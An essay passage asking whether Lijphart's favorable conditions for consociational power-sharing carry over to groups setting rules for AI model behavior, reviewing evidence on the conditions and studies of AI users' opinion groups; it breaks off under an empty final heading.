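# Do Lijphart's favorable conditions for power-sharing hold when groups set rules for AI behavior?

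## What are Lijphart's favorable conditions, and why apply them to AI rules?

In a consociational democracy, the leaders of a divided country's main groups govern jointly, instead of letting the larger side outvote the smaller. The political scientist Arend Lijphart gave the system that name in the late 1960s, after studying his native Netherlands, and later used "power-sharing" as a simpler term for it. He also listed favorable conditions, which are background facts about a country, such as the number and size of its groups, that make leaders more likely to set up power-sharing and the arrangement more likely to last.

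Lijphart had countries in mind, but a similar problem has since come up with artificial intelligence. A few companies write the rules on what AI models refuse and how they treat contested questions, and people of every religion and political persuasion use those models. If a vote among users settled the rules, large groups could impose their standards on small ones, so some writers want groups to have vetoes or self-rule over AI. Whether that could work depends partly on how closely AI users and their circumstances resemble the countries where power-sharing held.

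### A divided country with stable politics

In the 1950s political scientists expected divided countries to have unstable governments. A 1956 classification of democracies by Gabriel Almond, Lijphart's dissertation supervisor, linked the fragmented political cultures of continental Europe with weak government, and the more uniform cultures of Britain and the United States with stability. The Netherlands was an exception, divided but stable. Dutch society consisted of four blocs, known as pillars: Catholics, Calvinists, socialists and liberals. The pillars had their own parties, newspapers and associations, and the religious ones also had their own schools and hospitals. A Catholic could go from a Catholic kindergarten to a Catholic university, join a Catholic trade union, listen to a Catholic broadcaster, and have little contact with people outside the bloc.

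Lijphart calls a society organized in this way along its lines of division a plural society, and he calls its blocs segments. He was less concerned with how the pillars had formed than with why such fragmented societies had a stable political process. Wolff and Cordell explain in *Power sharing* that he found the main reason, though not the only one, in the behavior of their political elites.

The Dutch settlement of 1917 is his standard example of that behavior. For decades the religious parties had demanded that the state pay for their schools on the same terms as public ones, while socialists and many liberals had demanded the vote for all men. Party leaders traded support for each other's demands, and a revised constitution brought equal funding for religious schools, universal male suffrage and proportional representation.

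Lijphart found four devices in this arrangement and in others like it. The first is a grand coalition, in which the leaders of all significant segments govern together. Its simplest form is a cabinet that includes every group, but shifting coalitions or special councils can serve the same purpose, as Knappskog notes in *Consociationalism*, a review of the theory. Dutch cabinets did not always contain all four pillars, but no party ever governed alone with a majority of its own. In *The Evolution of Consociational Theory and Consociational Practices, 1965-2000*, Lijphart (2002) combined the number of parties in each cabinet with the size of its majority. By that measure, Dutch government was majoritarian only 12.8 percent of the time between 1945 and 1970.

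The mutual veto lets each segment block decisions that affect its vital interests. It can be written into a constitution or, as in the Netherlands, be an unwritten understanding that a majority will not force a school law on the Catholics. Proportionality means that segments receive public posts and money according to their size. Dutch religious schools, for example, received state funds for their pupils just as public schools did. Some questions cannot be settled proportionally, because a law either passes or fails. Leaders then combine several questions into a package and settle them in private talks, as they did in the trade of 1917. Segmental autonomy means that each segment runs the affairs that concern it alone. Members of different segments lived side by side in many Dutch towns, so self-rule belonged to organizations such as school boards and broadcasting associations more than to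 provinces.

Lijphart (1998), in *Consensus and Consensus Democracy*, lists eleven countries whose leaders adopted power-sharing, from Canada in 1840 to South Africa in 1994, most of them at a time of great tension or actual violence. Only the South Africans took an earlier agreement as their model. The Colombian peacemakers of 1958, for example, knew nothing of the Dutch settlement. The economist Arthur Lewis reached the same design in 1965 by asking what the divided countries of West Africa needed, without citing any working example. Lijphart argues that so much independent invention rules out a purely cultural explanation, and that power-sharing was the rational choice for leaders who faced civil strife. This makes it more plausible that the idea could carry over to new settings. But leaders reached agreement in all eleven cases, so the list doesn't show how often leaders in the same danger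 failed to agree.

The Dutch version did not last in its full form either. Lijphart dates its end to about 1967, and by his measure the majoritarian share of Dutch government rose to 37.3 percent between 1971 and 1996. Switzerland and Belgium, which are divided by language, stayed largely consociational into the 1990s. He infers that countries need power-sharing for longer when ethnicity and language divide them than when religion and ideology do.

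### The nine conditions

Lijphart used background conditions to explain why leaders in some countries succeed with these devices while others fail. He revised his list of conditions several times. The version he treats as final appeared in his 1985 book *Power-Sharing in South Africa*, where he used it to assess whether power-sharing was realistic for a democratic South Africa.

| No. | Condition (1985 list) | What it means and why it should help |
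|---|---|---|
| 1 | No majority segment | No group makes up more than half of the population, so none can expect to govern alone by winning a vote. |
| 2 | Segments of similar size | The groups are roughly equal in numbers, so their leaders bargain on a level footing. |
| 3 | Few segments | A handful of leaders can strike a deal; with many groups at the table, agreement is slow and hard to reach. |
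| 4 | Small population | Leaders in a small country tend to know one another, and its government has fewer and simpler decisions to make. |
| 5 | External threats | A danger from outside that all groups recognize gives them a reason to hold together. |
| 6 | Overarching loyalties | Members of different groups share an attachment, such as national feeling, that softens their disputes. |
| 7 | Socioeconomic equality | No group is much richer than another, so resentment over money does not come on top of the other divisions. |
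| 8 | Geographical concentration | Each group lives mostly in its own area, where it can run its own affairs through local or federal government. |
| 9 | Traditions of accommodation | The country has a history of settling disputes by compromise, and present leaders can draw on it. |

The Netherlands in its pillarized decades met most of these conditions. Catholics, the largest religious group, made up about two fifths of the population at mid-century. The country was small, and its leaders struck the bargain of 1917 while the First World War was being fought across the border. Geography helped less, because Catholics predominated in the south but the socialists and liberals had no region of their own.

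A favorable condition is already in place when leaders act, whereas a device is something they build, though the distinction can be unclear. Knappskog observes that the separation of segments is a device when leaders create it through separate institutions and a favorable condition when the segments already live apart.

The better-known 1977 list, from the book *Democracy in Plural Societies*, is rather different. Its first condition was a balance of power among the segments, which covered numbers, economic strength and cultural weight. At the time, Lijphart thought three or four segments was the best number. The 1977 list included external threats only as one of the advantages of being a small country. In 1985 he divided most of the balance-of-power condition into separate conditions on majorities, size, number and economic equality. He also dropped three conditions: a multiparty system,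 a party system that represents all the main divisions in society, and cross-cutting divisions. Two divisions cross-cut when they split people differently, as when each religion has both rich and poor members, so that opponents on one matter can be allies on another.

In 1997, Ian Lustick, one of Lijphart's fiercest critics, mocked the changing number of conditions. Lijphart replied that he had kept the same nine since 1985 and had revised earlier versions to improve the theory. Some revisions answered specific objections. For example, he added traditions of accommodation after the Dutch scholar Hans Daalder pointed out that elites in the Netherlands and Switzerland had a habit of compromise long before modern power-sharing. Whether any version of the list predicts success is a separate question, and *The favourable factors for consociational democracy* (1998) presents the dispute as a trade-off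 between the theory's power to explain and its usefulness as advice.

In 1990 Lijphart ranked two of the nine conditions, the absence of a majority segment and rough socioeconomic equality, above the other seven. In a 2002 footnote he came close to adding a tenth, the absence of claims to special rights by a country's original people. He reasoned that such claims complicate a bargain among groups. He had followed the heated debate over Maori claims on a visit to New Zealand in 1998, and he knew of similar tensions in Malaysia and Fiji.

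Lijphart's theory requires cooperation among leaders but does not list it as a favorable condition. In Knappskog's account, leaders must be committed to democracy and to the unity of the country, willing to compromise, and able to keep their followers' support while they do so. Their followers must accept bargains they had no part in making. Such leaders can establish power-sharing even where conditions are poor, while good conditions achieve nothing if leaders refuse to cooperate. Lijphart therefore calls the conditions helpful, but neither necessary nor sufficient. For AI, this means that favorable facts about the users would not be enough. The users would also need leaders who could compromise on their behalf and keep their support, as the heads of the Dutch pillars did with their followers.

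### How developers write rules for AI behavior

An AI model such as Claude learns its behavior in training, and its developer, the company that trains it, decides how it should behave. Leading developers now publish many of these decisions. In 2023 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published the first version of a document it calls a constitution, which it has since rewritten. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published a Model Spec since 2024. Both documents cover topics such as which requests a model should refuse, how far it should defer to the person using it, and how it should discuss politics. Deciding general rules like these is AI norm-setting.

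Some of the rules hold for everyone. For example, no customer can switch on help with building a biological weapon. Other rules are defaults that a user or a business building on the model may change, so a language teacher can ask for a stern tutor instead of a friendly one.

A written rule does not change a model until the developer uses it in training. In a common method, the model produces several answers to each of many sample requests. Human raters, or another AI model given the written principles, compare the answers and mark the better ones. Training then adjusts the model's internal settings to make answers like those more likely. Developers can also train a model on the text of the rules so that it learns to reason from them. The model's behavior never matches the document perfectly, so a group that wins an argument over the wording only partly controls how the model behaves.

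AI developers sometimes ask the public for input on how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, had about 1,000 Americans propose principles and vote on them, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge model answers, and changed parts of its Model Spec in response. Participants in exercises like these advise the developer, which makes the final decision.

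### The case for group consent

Counting opinions gives a small group little protection. Suppose that 100 raters compare two answers to a question about religious dress, and 80 prefer the first. A model that learns from the pooled judgments will tend to give that answer to everyone, including the 20 who preferred the second. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2024 that the usual way of training on many people's comparisons amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule under which an option scores a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. The raters may not know that their comparisons work like votes, and the rule makes no allowance for a matter that a minority regards as vital.

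*Epistemic Subordination* (2026), a law article, describes what this can mean for communities that maintain their own institutions. A religious school that adopts an AI-assisted curriculum takes on a model whose defaults reflect secular Western reasoning, and a minority-language classroom takes on one that treats its language as marginal. The Dutch pillars had a similar concern, and in 1917 the religious parties bargained for control over their own schools. But some of the article's evidence points to a different remedy. It cites tests in which the best models reached about 70 percent accuracy in English and 40 percent in languages such as Swahili, a gap that more and better data could narrow without any sharing of power. The argument for group consent is stronger where communities disagree about what a good answer is, because no improvement in accuracy would satisfy all of them.

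The case for applying Lijphart's conditions to AI rules depends partly on how much of that disagreement would survive discussion. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever growing ... quilt*, Joel Leibo and colleagues object to what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that rational people who talked for long enough under ideal conditions would arrive at a single ethics. Developers who accept the axiom can treat today's disagreements as errors to work through on the way to one correct set of rules. Leibo and colleagues expect systems that overlook lasting moral diversity to provoke resistance and erode trust. Lijphart's theory fits their view better than it fits the axiom, since Dutch Catholics and socialists governed together without first agreeing about God or property.

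### Proposals to share power over AI

Researchers in social choice, the mathematical study of voting, have developed a minority veto that does not require organized segments. Hervé Moulin devised the basic idea, the proportional veto core, in the early 1980s. It lets any group of voters block a share of the options proportional to the group's size. With *m* options and *n* voters, a group of *t* voters can veto *mt/n* options, rounded up to a whole number, minus one. If 100 voters face 100 candidate rules, for example, a group of 20 can veto 19 of them. The group blocks a given rule if there are at least 81 others that all 20 voters prefer to it. The core consists of the rules that no group blocks, and the final choice must come from it.

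*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) applies this to AI tools that draft statements for divided groups to agree on, such as the Habermas machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. These tools can choose from an almost endless supply of statements, so the paper provides algorithms that secure the veto without listing them all. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) adds information on which options voters disapprove of. It models the veto as a game in which each voter has a budget to spend on blocking candidates, and it recommends a version that balances minority protection against majority support. It tests its rules on five datasets, including elections and ethical judgments of AI.

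Under Lijphart's veto, the leaders of a known segment can block a decision when they judge that a vital interest is at stake. Moulin's veto belongs instead to any set of people whose rankings happen to line up, even if they have never heard of one another. It therefore needs no leaders, but this also means that nobody can trade a concession on one question for a gain on another, as the Dutch parties did with schools and the vote.

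The proposal closest to power-sharing by name comes from American constitutional law. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) argue that algorithms which allocate welfare or screen tenants for the state are instruments of public rule, and that the people subject to them must authorize their use. They build on three principles: covenant, meaning that authority comes from the governed; consociation, the joint rule of distinct communities; and resistance, the individual's right to refuse a system that intrudes on conscience. They take the idea of consociation chiefly from Johannes Althusius, the German political theorist who brought the word into politics in 1603 and from whom Lijphart borrowed it. They mention Lijphart in a footnote on the history of the term.

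Mei and Broyde want existing bodies to have the power to accept or reject government algorithms within their own domains. A Native American tribe would decide alone on software that manages tribal enrollment, since the US Supreme Court held in 1978, in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*, that federal courts could not use the Indian Civil Rights Act to override a tribe's membership rules. Public-housing tenants would act through their resident councils, which federal regulations already recognize as their sole representative, and could in some cases veto a tool that screens applicants or sets the order of repairs. States could turn down federal money that required them to use a particular system. Of Lijphart's four devices, this scheme relies on segmental autonomy and the veto. It offers much less guidance on how the communities would govern together when a single rule must bind them all.

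That limits what it can contribute to the rules for a general-purpose model. A tribe or a housing council has a limited legal domain, and a refusal there leaves everyone else free to carry on, but the default behavior of a chatbot with users in almost every country has no such limits. Mei and Broyde also do not explain why some bodies should have standing and others, such as churches, unions and school boards, should not. In the Netherlands, the pillars had settled that question through decades of organizing before the bargain of 1917.

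Nobody appears to have applied Lijphart's list of conditions to AI norm-setting. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) cites his 1977 book but is about what language models could do for democracy. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) also starts from a different question, and offers organizations a framework, the Democracy Levels, for making their decisions about AI more democratic. Any judgment on how the nine conditions fare among AI users is therefore an inference from evidence gathered for other purposes. The conditions are still worth applying because vetoes and rights of refusal are already on offer for AI, and Lijphart's list is the best-known attempt to identify where such devices are likely to hold.

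## How well do the conditions predict success?

Applying Lijphart's conditions to AI users is only as reliable as the conditions themselves, and there is little evidence that they predict success. Some of them probably help, but nobody has measured by how much, and the conduct of leaders seems to explain at least as much as the conditions do.

### The objection that they are no conditions at all

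On Lijphart's account, a country may succeed with none of the nine conditions or fail with all of them. The Dutch political scientist van Schendelen objected in *The Views of Arend Lijphart and Collected Criticisms* (1984) that if a condition can be present or absent, necessary or unnecessary, it might as well not be a condition. Another critic had already suspected that the link between the conditions and success was imaginary. Adriano Pappalardo, who wrote the most detailed critique, insisted in 1981 that a real condition must be present in every country concerned, a test that hardly any of Lijphart's conditions passed.

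Lijphart (1987), in *De pacificatietheorie en haar critici*, a Dutch version of a chapter from his 1985 book, replied that his critics wanted a kind of law that social science almost never finds. He gave the example of age and voting. Young people vote less often than older people, so age helps predict who will turn out. But being young is neither necessary nor sufficient for not voting, because some older people stay at home and many young people vote. In the same way, he argued, a tradition of compromise makes success more likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

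Lijphart is right about the logic, but he had much less evidence for his list than researchers have for the effect of age on turnout. They can measure that effect using the records of many thousands of voters. Lijphart had seven main cases: Belgium, the Netherlands, Austria, Switzerland, Lebanon, Malaysia and Cyprus. He counted only Cyprus as a failure, which leaves very little to compare the successes with.

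The presence of an external threat does not distinguish Cyprus, where power-sharing failed, from the successes. Lijphart observed that in all seven countries, including Cyprus, a danger that every segment recognized arose at crucial moments, through an international crisis, a foreign occupation or colonial rule. Yet he also blames outside powers for ending power-sharing in Lebanon, which he treats as a success from 1943 until Palestinian, Syrian and Israeli intervention led to civil war in 1975. He can reconcile these claims because a threat is favorable only if all segments see it as a common danger, but it is hard to know whether they will before the danger arrives.

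Van Schendelen also complained that Lijphart's method was impressionistic. Lijphart largely accepted the word, but answered that scholars who insist on exact measurement get stuck in it and never reach the more important job of relating one thing to another. In 2002 he conceded that the critics were at least partly right about measurement, and said he had tried hard to be more precise and failed. *Lijphart, Lakatos, and Consociationalism* (Lustick 1997) made the harsher charge that Lijphart had abandoned the normal standards of social science to protect an attractive and widely applicable theory. Rough categories can be good enough when there are many cases and a strong pattern, but here there are only seven cases, and a different verdict on Lebanon alone would double the number of failures.

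### Fourteen factors, added up

Matthijs Bogaards, whose 1998 review of the conditions is the most thorough, counted 14 different factors in Lijphart's writings between 1968 and 1985, only four of which appeared throughout. Even if every change was an improvement, an author who revises a list after studying certain countries will tend to produce one that fits them. The list has not changed since 1985, so the settlements of the 1990s in South Africa, Bosnia and Northern Ireland can serve as a fairer test.

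Knappskog reports that Bogaards also objected to the numerical scores Lijphart gave the conditions in his 1985 book, because this scoring assumes that all the conditions matter equally. Suppose one country has a large population but no majority segment, while another has a small population and a majority segment, and they are otherwise alike. Their total scores are the same, but the first country has better prospects by Lijphart's own later ranking. A total means little until someone has worked out how much weight each condition should have, and that would take far more cases than Lijphart had.

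Another objection is that Lijphart's list does not separate conditions that may help leaders reach an agreement from those that may help it survive. Pappalardo, for example, thought power-sharing depends on segments whose relative sizes stay stable, which is mainly a point about survival.

### What fifty years of articles can tell us

*What Do We Know about Power Sharing after 50 Years?* (Farag, Jung and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest survey of the evidence. Farag and colleagues searched three social science databases for English-language articles from 1969 to 2018 with "power sharing", "consociational" or a variant in the title, abstract or keywords. The search returned 3,171 records, including 1,439 duplicates. After removing the duplicates, book reviews, purely theoretical articles, work on power-sharing under authoritarian rule and studies of transnational bodies such as the European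 Union, they had 373 empirical articles. A researcher read each article in full and recorded 23 pieces of information, including the effects it reported and the background factors it linked to success.

Of the 373 articles, 229 report positive effects of power-sharing, such as peace or more moderate politics, and 45 report negative ones. Another 19 report both, and 78 report no effects, mostly because they study how power-sharing comes about. Nearly four fifths of the articles that reported effects found only positive ones. Good and bad results appeared both in systems that fix each group's share of power in advance, as Belgium does, and in systems that leave the shares to voters. Farag and colleagues take this as a sign that something other than institutional design explains why power-sharing works in some countries and fails in others. Lijphart's conditions could be part of that explanation.

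Farag and colleagues' findings on the conditions do not match Lijphart's ranking. Articles most often link success to the geographical concentration of groups (79 articles). Far fewer link it to the two conditions Lijphart considers most important, the absence of a majority (28) and socioeconomic equality (14). Farag and colleagues conclude that there is reason to doubt whether those two deserve their special status. They also read the result on geography as support for Lijphart's view that groups get on better when they live apart.

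These numbers are counts of articles, not estimates of how much each condition matters. An article that credits territory with peace in Belgium adds one to the count whether territory mattered a lot or a little. Ten such articles would add ten, even though they all describe the same case. Scholars also write far more about some places than others, with 81 of the 373 articles covering Northern Ireland and 47 covering Bosnia. Geography could also come up more often simply because it is easier to observe. A scholar can see from a map where groups live, but comparing their incomes takes data that may not exist. The counts don't support Lijphart's ranking, but they can't establish a different one.

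Few of these scholars set out to test the conditions. Only 20 of the articles take them as their main subject, and all 20 study a single country or compare a few. In the whole set, 245 articles study one case and just 27 use a large sample. Farag and colleagues caution that they left out books, including classic works on the subject, and that journals may prefer to publish positive results. They also define power-sharing much more broadly than Lijphart does, counting any arrangement that stops one party from holding all critical power, including temporary deals to end a civil war.

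For AI, the review's most important limit is that it excludes transnational cases, so it contains no evidence on how the conditions work among people spread across many countries with no common government.

Bogaards, Helms and Lijphart, in *The Importance of Consociationalism for Twenty-First Century Politics and Political Science*, doubt that statistics would give a better answer. They discuss a 2019 study by Kelly, which they consider the most careful attempt to identify consociational democracies from existing datasets. For the years 1975 to 1995 she found only five in the world: Belgium, Switzerland, Madagascar, Nigeria and South Africa, three of them for no more than a few years. With looser criteria she could add Lebanon, Malaysia, India, Afghanistan and Ethiopia, mostly for very short periods. Bogaards and colleagues object that this hardly resembles the list specialists would draw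 up, so any statistical result based on it would be unsound. Even a perfect list would contain perhaps a few dozen cases, while nine conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 512 ways.

### Six attempts compared

With so few cases, a close comparison may be more informative than a count. Schneckener (2000), in *Making Power-Sharing Work*, compared six attempts at power-sharing between ethnic or national groups in Europe and regarded two, Belgium and South Tyrol, as successes. Belgium has required equal numbers of Dutch- and French-speaking ministers since 1970. In South Tyrol, a mostly German-speaking province of northern Italy, German- and Italian-speakers have governed together since 1972.

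Two others had failed. Cyprus became independent in 1960 with a Greek president and a Turkish vice-president, each of whom could veto decisions, and the arrangement broke down in violence in 1963. In Northern Ireland, Protestant and Catholic leaders agreed in 1973 to form a joint government, which fell in May 1974 after a Protestant general strike. The last two cases, Bosnia after the Dayton peace agreement of 1995 and Northern Ireland after the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, were still undecided when he wrote.

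Schneckener checked each case against eleven conditions. Six are structural: a balance in group size, similar living standards, separate territories, a shared loyalty, cross-cutting divisions, and a moderate number of parties within each group. The other five concern the people involved: leaders can win their followers' support for a compromise, all sides accept the settlement, there is a tradition of compromise, every relevant group takes part, and the groups make the deal themselves instead of having outside powers impose it. Five of the eleven roughly match conditions on Lijphart's 1985 list. In the table, a condition counts as met if Schneckener judged it fully or largely met.

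| Case | Structural conditions met (of 6) | Conditions about actors met (of 5) | Total (of 11) | Outcome as of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, since 1970 | 6 | 5 | 11 | Success |
| South Tyrol, since 1972 | 3 | 5 | 8 | Success |
| Northern Ireland, 1998 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Open |
| Bosnia, 1995 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Open |
| Cyprus, 1960–63 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Failure |
| Northern Ireland, 1973–74 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Failure |

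Schneckener concludes that power-sharing is more likely to succeed when more conditions are met, and that the conditions about actors matter more than the structural ones. His best evidence is South Tyrol, where power-sharing succeeded with only half of the structural conditions met. He also attributes most of the difference between Northern Ireland in 1973 and in 1998 to the actors. On his view, Bosnia was in trouble because its leaders met none of the conditions about actors, even though it met as many structural conditions as South Tyrol.

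The conditions match the outcomes closely, but in only four settled cases. Both successes met the same eight of the eleven conditions and neither failure met any of those eight, so the comparison can't show which of the eight made the difference. It is more useful for finding out which conditions power-sharing can do without. South Tyrol succeeded even though Italian-speakers were still better off when the two sides made their deal, so it hardly met the condition of socioeconomic equality, one of the two Lijphart ranks highest.

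Some of the scores are also debatable. Schneckener gives Bosnia full marks for economic equality because the war had left every group badly off. He counts South Tyrol as balanced because Italian-speakers form the majority in the larger region around it, although two thirds of the province's own people speak German. Some of the conditions about actors are also hard to tell apart from success. If no party questions a settlement, the settlement is already working. This overlap helps explain why such conditions fit the outcomes so well. It also makes them less useful for prediction, since nobody can observe them until the groups have begun to bargain.

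#### Bosnia and Northern Ireland since 2000

Schneckener expected Northern Ireland to do better than Bosnia. Neither has gone back to war. But Northern Ireland went without a functioning joint government for more than nine years in total: from October 2002 to May 2007, from January 2017 to January 2020 and from February 2022 to February 2024. The parties returned to power-sharing each time. Bosnia's common institutions stayed in place, but when its leaders could not agree, the international official who oversees the peace agreement imposed laws and dismissed elected politicians.

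Scholars still disagree about Northern Ireland, according to Bogaards and colleagues, while almost any article on Bosnia describes its political system as dysfunctional. The articles that Farag and colleagues reviewed credit Bosnian power-sharing with keeping the peace but blame it for political stalemate and deeper ethnic division. So Schneckener's forecast was right if success means that local leaders can repair the arrangement themselves, but Northern Ireland also did poorly if success means a government that functions without long breaks.

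Lustick points out that in 1975 Lijphart judged Northern Ireland unfit for power-sharing and recommended partition. Conditions there then changed. By Schneckener's figures, Catholics made up about a third of the population in 1971 and more than 40 percent twenty years later, and British reforms narrowed the economic gap between them and Protestants. Bogaards had argued that, in general, politics can alter the conditions. Because a poor score describes a place at one moment, Lijphart's verdict might have been reasonable in 1975 even if it predicted poorly what would happen by 1998.

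#### Belgium and South Africa

Belgium meets all eleven of Schneckener's conditions, and Lijphart has called it the most thorough example of consociational democracy. But Knappskog finds that Belgium scores no better than South Africa on Lijphart's 1985 list, because Dutch-speakers are a majority and loyalty to the country as a whole is not strong. Schneckener counted both of those conditions as met, reasoning that Dutch-speakers, about 60 percent of the country, are a minority in Brussels, and that both language groups largely respect the monarchy.

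Lijphart saw the comparison as a reason for optimism about South Africa. Knappskog notes that it could equally be a reason for pessimism about Belgium. Belgian power-sharing has lasted, while scholars disagree over whether South Africa still had power-sharing after the permanent constitution of 1996. Theodor Hanf thought it did not, and Lijphart thought it mostly did. If a textbook case and a doubtful one get similar scores, the total is a poor guide to outcomes. The reasons behind each score are more informative, but two careful scholars reached opposite conclusions about them when looking at the same country.

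### Background facts or leaders' choices?

Bogaards thought that these difficulties had a common source. Lijphart uses the conditions to explain why leaders cooperate, but he also holds that determined leaders can cooperate whatever the conditions are. If leaders can always cooperate, the conditions explain little, but if the conditions decide whether they cooperate, there is little point in advising them to share power. Lijphart's use of probabilities reduces this conflict but does not resolve it, because he does not say how much choice the conditions leave to leaders.

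A favorable condition may also be as much a result of successful power-sharing as a cause of it. A tradition of compromise consists largely of earlier leaders' choices, and a shared loyalty may grow out of decades of governing together. Farag and colleagues report that the theory has still not resolved this problem. They note that leaders in Iraq and Lebanon, who work under different power-sharing rules, have often reached the same kind of gridlock, so institutions don't determine how leaders behave either. Donald Horowitz goes further and sees no reason to assume that leaders will want to reduce conflict at all.

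Bogaards proposed starting with the leaders and treating a condition as important only to the extent that it affects their choices. The absence of a majority, for example, matters because a leader who can't win alone has a reason to bargain. This seems the most useful way to read the list outside the countries it came from, because analysts can then look at what a condition changes for the people who have to strike the deal rather than whether it is formally met.

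### What follows when a condition fails

If Lijphart is right that the conditions shift probabilities, a missing condition should lower one's estimate of success. The size of the drop depends on how much more common the condition is among successes than among failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a condition was present in 60 percent of successful attempts and 40 percent of failed ones. Learning that it was missing should lower a 50 percent estimate only to 40 percent. If nine such conditions were missing, each independent of the others, the estimate would fall to about 2.5 percent.

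The conditions are not independent, though. Schneckener points out that cross-cutting divisions can encourage a shared loyalty, and that a tradition of compromise makes people readier to accept a settlement. If a setting fails several related conditions, counting each failure separately partly counts the same problem more than once, so 2.5 percent would be far too pessimistic. Nobody knows the real percentages, and for a few conditions even the direction of the effect is disputed. Pappalardo, for example, argued that an external threat can divide a country as easily as unite it.

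The inference is even weaker in a new setting, because all this evidence comes from countries and provinces. A condition should count there only if the reason behind it also applies. The users of a popular AI model are not a small population, but if a few dozen people negotiated the rules for them, those people could know one another as well as the leaders of a small country do. It is more doubtful that their decisions would also be few and simple.

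A failed condition also doesn't show that another arrangement would do better. Lijphart claimed that power-sharing has a better chance than majority rule in a plural society, and the facts that make power-sharing difficult may also hinder majority rule. Likewise, a condition that AI users meet is only weak evidence that power-sharing would work for them.

It is more serious if the theory's basic assumptions don't hold. All the cases in this literature had groups that people could identify, leaders who could make agreements for them, and a government whose powers they could divide. Without these, it makes no sense to ask whether the groups are few or equally rich. So before asking how many groups of AI users there are, or how large they are, one has to ask whether AI users form groups of this kind at all.

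## Are AI users divided into the kind of groups the theory needs?

AI users disagree about how models should behave, but as a whole they do not form segments. In the largest recent study, a person's country and social background together account for less than half of the variation in how much people agree with AI models. Many users belong to organized communities, such as churches and trade unions, but these rarely organize how their members use AI.

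Lijphart drew up four tests of whether a society is plural, in reply to a challenge from the political scientist Jürg Steiner. The tests are whether one can identify the segments exactly, whether one can state the size of each precisely, whether the boundaries between segments match those between political, social and economic organizations, and whether the segments' parties get the same level of support from one election to the next. The Netherlands of the 1950s came close to passing all four. Lijphart does not consider New Zealand a plural society, despite the dispute he saw there over Maori claims. So a population can include a minority with serious grievances and still not be plural, which may also be true of AI users.

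### The opinion groups of 2023

In the 1950s most Dutch people knew which pillar they and their neighbors belonged to. AI users have no comparable labels, so researchers have tried to find groups in their opinions. The best-known attempt is the 2023 exercise by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024). The two organizations recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and left out people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. They cast 38,252 votes and proposed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant material.

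The software then placed each participant on a flat map based on their votes, with people who voted alike close together. A procedure called k-means put a few centers on the map, assigned each person to the nearest one, moved each center to the middle of the people assigned to it, and repeated the last two steps until the groups stopped changing. This produced two opinion groups.

K-means will divide any set of points into groups, even if the points are evenly spread. The two groups are therefore weak evidence that Americans fall into two camps on AI, and the votes themselves suggest that they don't. Huang and colleagues scored each statement's divisiveness as one minus the gap between the shares of "agree" and "disagree" votes, so unanimity scores 0 and an even split scores 1. The median statement scored 0.25, which is a majority of seven to one if nobody passes.

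The groups still affected the outcome. The researchers ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the estimated share of one group that agrees by the estimated share of the other. A statement accepted by 86 percent of each group would score 0.74, just above the 0.723 needed to enter the public constitution. A statement accepted by 99 percent of the larger group but only 60 percent of the smaller would have almost the same overall support, about 85 percent, but it would score 0.59 and be left out. This scoring gives a small group some of the protection that Lijphart's mutual veto gives a segment.

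But a cluster like this is not a segment. It exists only after people have voted, so nobody could have known of it or felt loyal to it while voting. It has no newspaper, meetings or leaders, so nobody could bargain for it as the Dutch party leaders did for their followers in 1917. Its membership also depends on which statements people proposed, whereas a Dutch Catholic stayed a Catholic whatever was on the agenda. Another fifty statements about religion could have grouped the voters differently.

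According to *Democratic AI is Possible*, Anthropic later used one of the public clauses from the exercise to train a model it released. Meta has since held public forums on AI, OpenAI has paid for experiments with democratic input, and Google DeepMind has run its own project. These efforts collect opinions from samples of the public but don't give people who share an opinion a way to organize.

### Do countries divide users more clearly?

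Countries are more promising candidates because they have names, known members and governments. But even when two countries differ sharply on average, most of the disagreement can be within each country. Suppose 70 percent of people in one country want a chatbot to affirm religious belief, compared with 30 percent in another country of the same size. Country would account for only 16 percent of the variation in what people want, and anyone who guessed each person's preference from their country's majority would be wrong 30 percent of the time.

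Country matters more than other single characteristics in surveys of general values. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about matters such as religion, family and politics. The paper compares how far the pattern of answers shifts when one characteristic of the respondents changes. On a scale where 0 means identical patterns, a change of country shifts the answers by 0.478 on average, compared with 0.288 for education, 0.281 for income, 0.272 for age and 0.214 for gender. But as in the invented example, people within each country can still disagree deeply even when the shift between countries is large.

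Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, come closer to measuring the two against each other. They took survey answers about values and opinions from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They put the same questions to ten AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each, and used each model's most common answer. They then scored every person from 0 to 1 on how close their answers were to each model's. Country alone explained between 7.3 and 27.8 percent of the variation in these scores, depending on the model. That was at least as much as the combined effect of 15 social characteristics, including education, income, religion and age. Country and social characteristics together explained between 27.8 and 42.8 percent, which left more than half of the variation unexplained for every model, though some of that is surely chance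 and careless answering.

When Wightman and colleagues repeated the analysis on 21 questions about basic personal values, country explained much less for most models. They suspect that the broader set of questions reflects each country's political climate and media. Scholars of values already disagree about how much country matters. Some hold that people differ far more within countries than between them, while others hold that nations shape values more than religion or social background does.

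These scores are seriously limited here because they measure agreement with a model, not what people want from it. Two people who differ from the model in opposite directions can get the same score, so the scores could hide a division as well as reveal one.

#### What people choose when they see the answers

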